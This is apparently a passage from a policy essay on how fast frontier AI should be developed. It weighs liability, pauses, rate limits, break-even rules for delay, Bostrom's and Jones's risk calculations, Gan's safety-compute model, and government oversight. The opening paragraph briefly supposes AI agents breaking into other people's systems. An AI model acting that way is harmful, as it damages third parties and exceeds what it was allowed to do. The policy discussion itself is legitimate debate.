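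*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) proposes liability in place of a negotiated pace. Karpf argues that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay when their AI agents broke into other people's systems, and if the government strictly enforced this. The leading companies would have no special role in setting the speed. Liability can slow an industry. Joshua Gans cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability (Gans, 2024). But the lost patents could cover useful inventions as well as dangerous ones, and the threat of damages is still a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

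How much a slowdown protects the leaders also depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's time horizon is 27 hours, the follower's is 13.5, and both double every 3.6 months. If the government forbids anything above 27 hours, the follower catches up in 3.6 months. If it instead lengthens everyone's doubling time to 7.2 months, the leader's time horizon stays twice as long as the follower's, and its lead in time grows from 3.6 months to 7.2. A leading company that supported a fixed ceiling would be giving up its lead, and its rivals could see that. It would give up much less under the mix Amodei prefers, which combines limits on the rate of progress with tight controls on chip exports.

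### The cost of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any slowdown will leave some people to die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time.

Adapting the test for under-regulation gives a break-even rule for delays. Let p and q now be the chances of disaster without the delay and with it, L the loss from a disaster, and b the benefit that people forgo in each year of delay. A delay of D years is worthwhile if

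(p − q) × L > D × b.

The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points, that a delay must exceed to pass.

| Loss from a disaster | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of benefits | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 years of benefits | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500 years of benefits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The case for a delay depends on how much risk there is to remove. If a disaster would mean losing 50 years of AI's benefits, someone who puts its chance at 1% should reject a one-year delay even if it would eliminate the risk, because the expected gain is only half a year of benefits. Someone who puts the chance at 30% needs to believe only that a year of safety work would cut it by a fifteenth, to 28%.

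The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, makes the most radical case for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose a person has 40 years left and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,000. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 96%. The numbers are invented, but similar reasoning leads Bostrom to find that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

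That calculation compares launching with never launching, but the same reasoning can favour waiting a year. Let p be the danger of launching now, q the danger of launching a year later, and m a person's chance of dying during that year. The person lives to enjoy the benefits with probability 1 − p if the launch happens now, and (1 − m)(1 − q) if it happens a year later. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If p is 20%, someone with that average risk should wait if the year's work reduces the danger to below 19.4%. A very ill person with a 10% chance of dying within the year should wait only if it falls below about 11%. Even people who care only about their own survival would therefore disagree about the pace, depending on their age and health.

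Bostrom thinks the best strategy in many cases is for developers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his summary of this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends heavily on counting only people who are alive today. If later generations count too, a disaster could destroy 10,000 years of benefits or more, and a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would defend the narrower view only as one part of a fuller ethics, not as correct all things considered. A critic there expected people to quote the paper as general support for speed anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle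 Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

Restraint can do serious harm even when it is well meant. Grace cites vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year. Nobody knows how many of those people earlier trials would have saved. Grace uses the case to show that societies do hold technologies back, but it is also a warning about the harm a delay can do when it has no end date.

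### What economists say about the best pace

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should accept a 33% chance. If extra income loses its value faster, the figure drops to 2% or less, because rich people gain more from extra years of life than from extra goods. It rises again to 25% if AI also halves death rates from other causes, so the case for speed depends more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

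In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones instead estimates how much removing a danger is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of national income annually, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

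Delay could cost more than that. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30% a year by the end of the century. If the economy grew 3% instead of 30% during a one-year delay, it would be about a fifth smaller at any later date than without the delay. But everyone would be far richer by then, so the missing fifth would matter less to them than a fifth of today's income, and Jones's results suggest the difference is large.

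Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for caution without assuming extinction. In the model from their paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about a technology's harms over time, and the best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the harms are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The model covers adoption across the economy, so it supports caution in hospitals or banks more directly than it supports a limit on training. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also focus on products in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They propose that a regulator either approve a system immediately or send it to a controlled trial, then release or withdraw it depending on the results.

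Li Gan's model covers frontier development from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. A laboratory divides its growing compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1% and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival.

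Gan then asks how productive safety research must be for the laboratory to keep both promises. Without safety work, the final model's monthly risk is about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory must halve the risk almost six times. At his central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety. The laboratory therefore needs about 17 months, and it has at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he estimates, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy.

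If safety research is productive enough, the gain from slowing down is very large. Gan's main policy starts with a period of safety research alone, then follows the normal path of development. At the lowest productivity at which the policy works, it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service, including all of the value from the first two years. At his central estimate of productivity, 7.5 months of safety research is enough, and customers lose about 4%. The risk estimates come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which is unusually worried, so they can't settle whether a slowdown is worthwhile. But a fall of 67 percentage points for a delay of a year or less easily passes the break-even rule. If a catastrophe would wipe out 50 years of benefits, the delay would be worthwhile even if Gan's inputs overstated the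 fall by a factor of thirty.

Jones's 5% depends on how effectively spending reduces risk, and Gan's two promises depend on how quickly safety research reduces it. Nobody has measured either. Some people oppose delay because they doubt that safety research works, and others support it because they think a year or two would be enough. They disagree more about how much safety research can reduce risk than about the value of growth.

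### The jump after a pause

Factories keep making chips during a pause, and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, a company could use all of those chips and ideas at once. Grace lists a related objection, that faster progress now is safer because it makes progress smoother.

Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of the jump. His laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for t months at the start, then returns to its usual share of a much larger stock of chips. It reaches the last milestone after T months, where

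2^(T/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1.

| Length of pause | From restart to last milestone | Delay to last milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays the last milestone by only about five months, because progress that would have taken 18 months takes 11 after the pause. New ideas that nobody has yet applied would make this catch-up faster. It would be slower if companies expected a long pause and bought fewer chips.

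Gan shows how the same stock of chips could instead make the restart safer. After a year's wait, the laboratory can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. But it has to hold itself to that path just when its rivals are restarting too and it could go twice as fast. A pause without a rule for the restart could leave people with less time to react than no pause. A steady limit on the rate of progress avoids this problem as long as nobody lifts it suddenly.

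The value of a pause also depends on what the company does during it. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A company that spends a pause serving customers and does no safety research extends the time in which an existing model can do harm and learns little.

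### Surveillance and government power

A government can't enforce a slowdown unless it knows what developers are doing. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rules strict enough to hold back AI-driven growth would generally need lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered developers. Thompson objects on principle, because he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify the loss of freedom. If keeping that freedom leads to doomsday, he is content with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". But a disaster would also kill people who had not made that choice.

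The amount of monitoring depends on the rule. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe for each of several proposals, including these four:

| Rule | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing work, and the safety research it publishes |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
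| AI research may use only models from some months ago | Which model the researchers use |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The first three require access to a company's records and data centres, but not watching private citizens. The ceiling on risk leaves a company the most freedom in how it works, but it gives assessors the most power, because they would decide whether the company could continue based on a risk nobody can measure directly.

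Koonin's proposals are fairly intrusive. He would make frontier laboratories keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents that a government body could inspect in confidence. He also sees merit in bank-style examiners who could require a company to fix problems early. He does not call for prior approval, and he points out that a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, while an AI laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin and supporters of a slowdown agree on much of the inspection but disagree mainly about whether inspectors should be able to stop a training run.

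The longer a slowdown lasts, the more organizations a government must inspect. If training costs keep falling as fast as they did for models like GPT-3, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. A government could enforce a two-year slowdown by watching a handful of companies, but to maintain a ban for a decade it would have to watch universities and small firms too, and eventually restrict ordinary computers.

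Power could also become concentrated in the government. Officials who decide which models a company may train will know which are strongest, and could exempt military projects or punish a company for its politics. The American suspensions of the summer, which had no published criteria, are a reason to take this risk seriously. A law can reduce it with fixed thresholds, appeals to a court and an expiry date for the powers. Without such a law, a few executives make the same decisions with even less public control. The choice between the two depends on whether people distrust their government more than the companies, which will reasonably differ from one country to another.

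### Harm from systems already in use

A limit on training does not help someone whose job application an existing system has wrongly rejected. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues argued from such harms when they rejected the 2023 pause letter. Koonin makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders and already do. He also thinks most public anger is about how employers, police and media companies use AI, and about how much energy it needs.

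A pause could even make these harms worse. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally uses 45% of its compute to serve customers. If it had to stop all research and use all its compute for customers, that share would more than double, and employers and advertisers could use existing systems far more. Moving the research compute to safety work instead would avoid that increase, but neither kind of pause would repair existing systems.

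The usual reply is that a legislature can limit training and regulate hiring software at the same time. It can, though committees have limited time and tend to spend most of it on the most dramatic danger. Slower frontier development would help somewhat with present harms, since a court or a labour inspector could finish studying one system before employers replaced it with another, but legislatures would still need to regulate how AI is used.

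Koonin also argues that critics worried about bias and accountability should want the United States to keep its lead, because developers elsewhere may not answer to courts or public pressure. This argument is more convincing for dangers that cross borders than for harms at work. If an American employer uses a Chinese open-weight model to reject job applicants, American employment law still applies to the employer, and the applicants' protection depends on how well officials enforce it.
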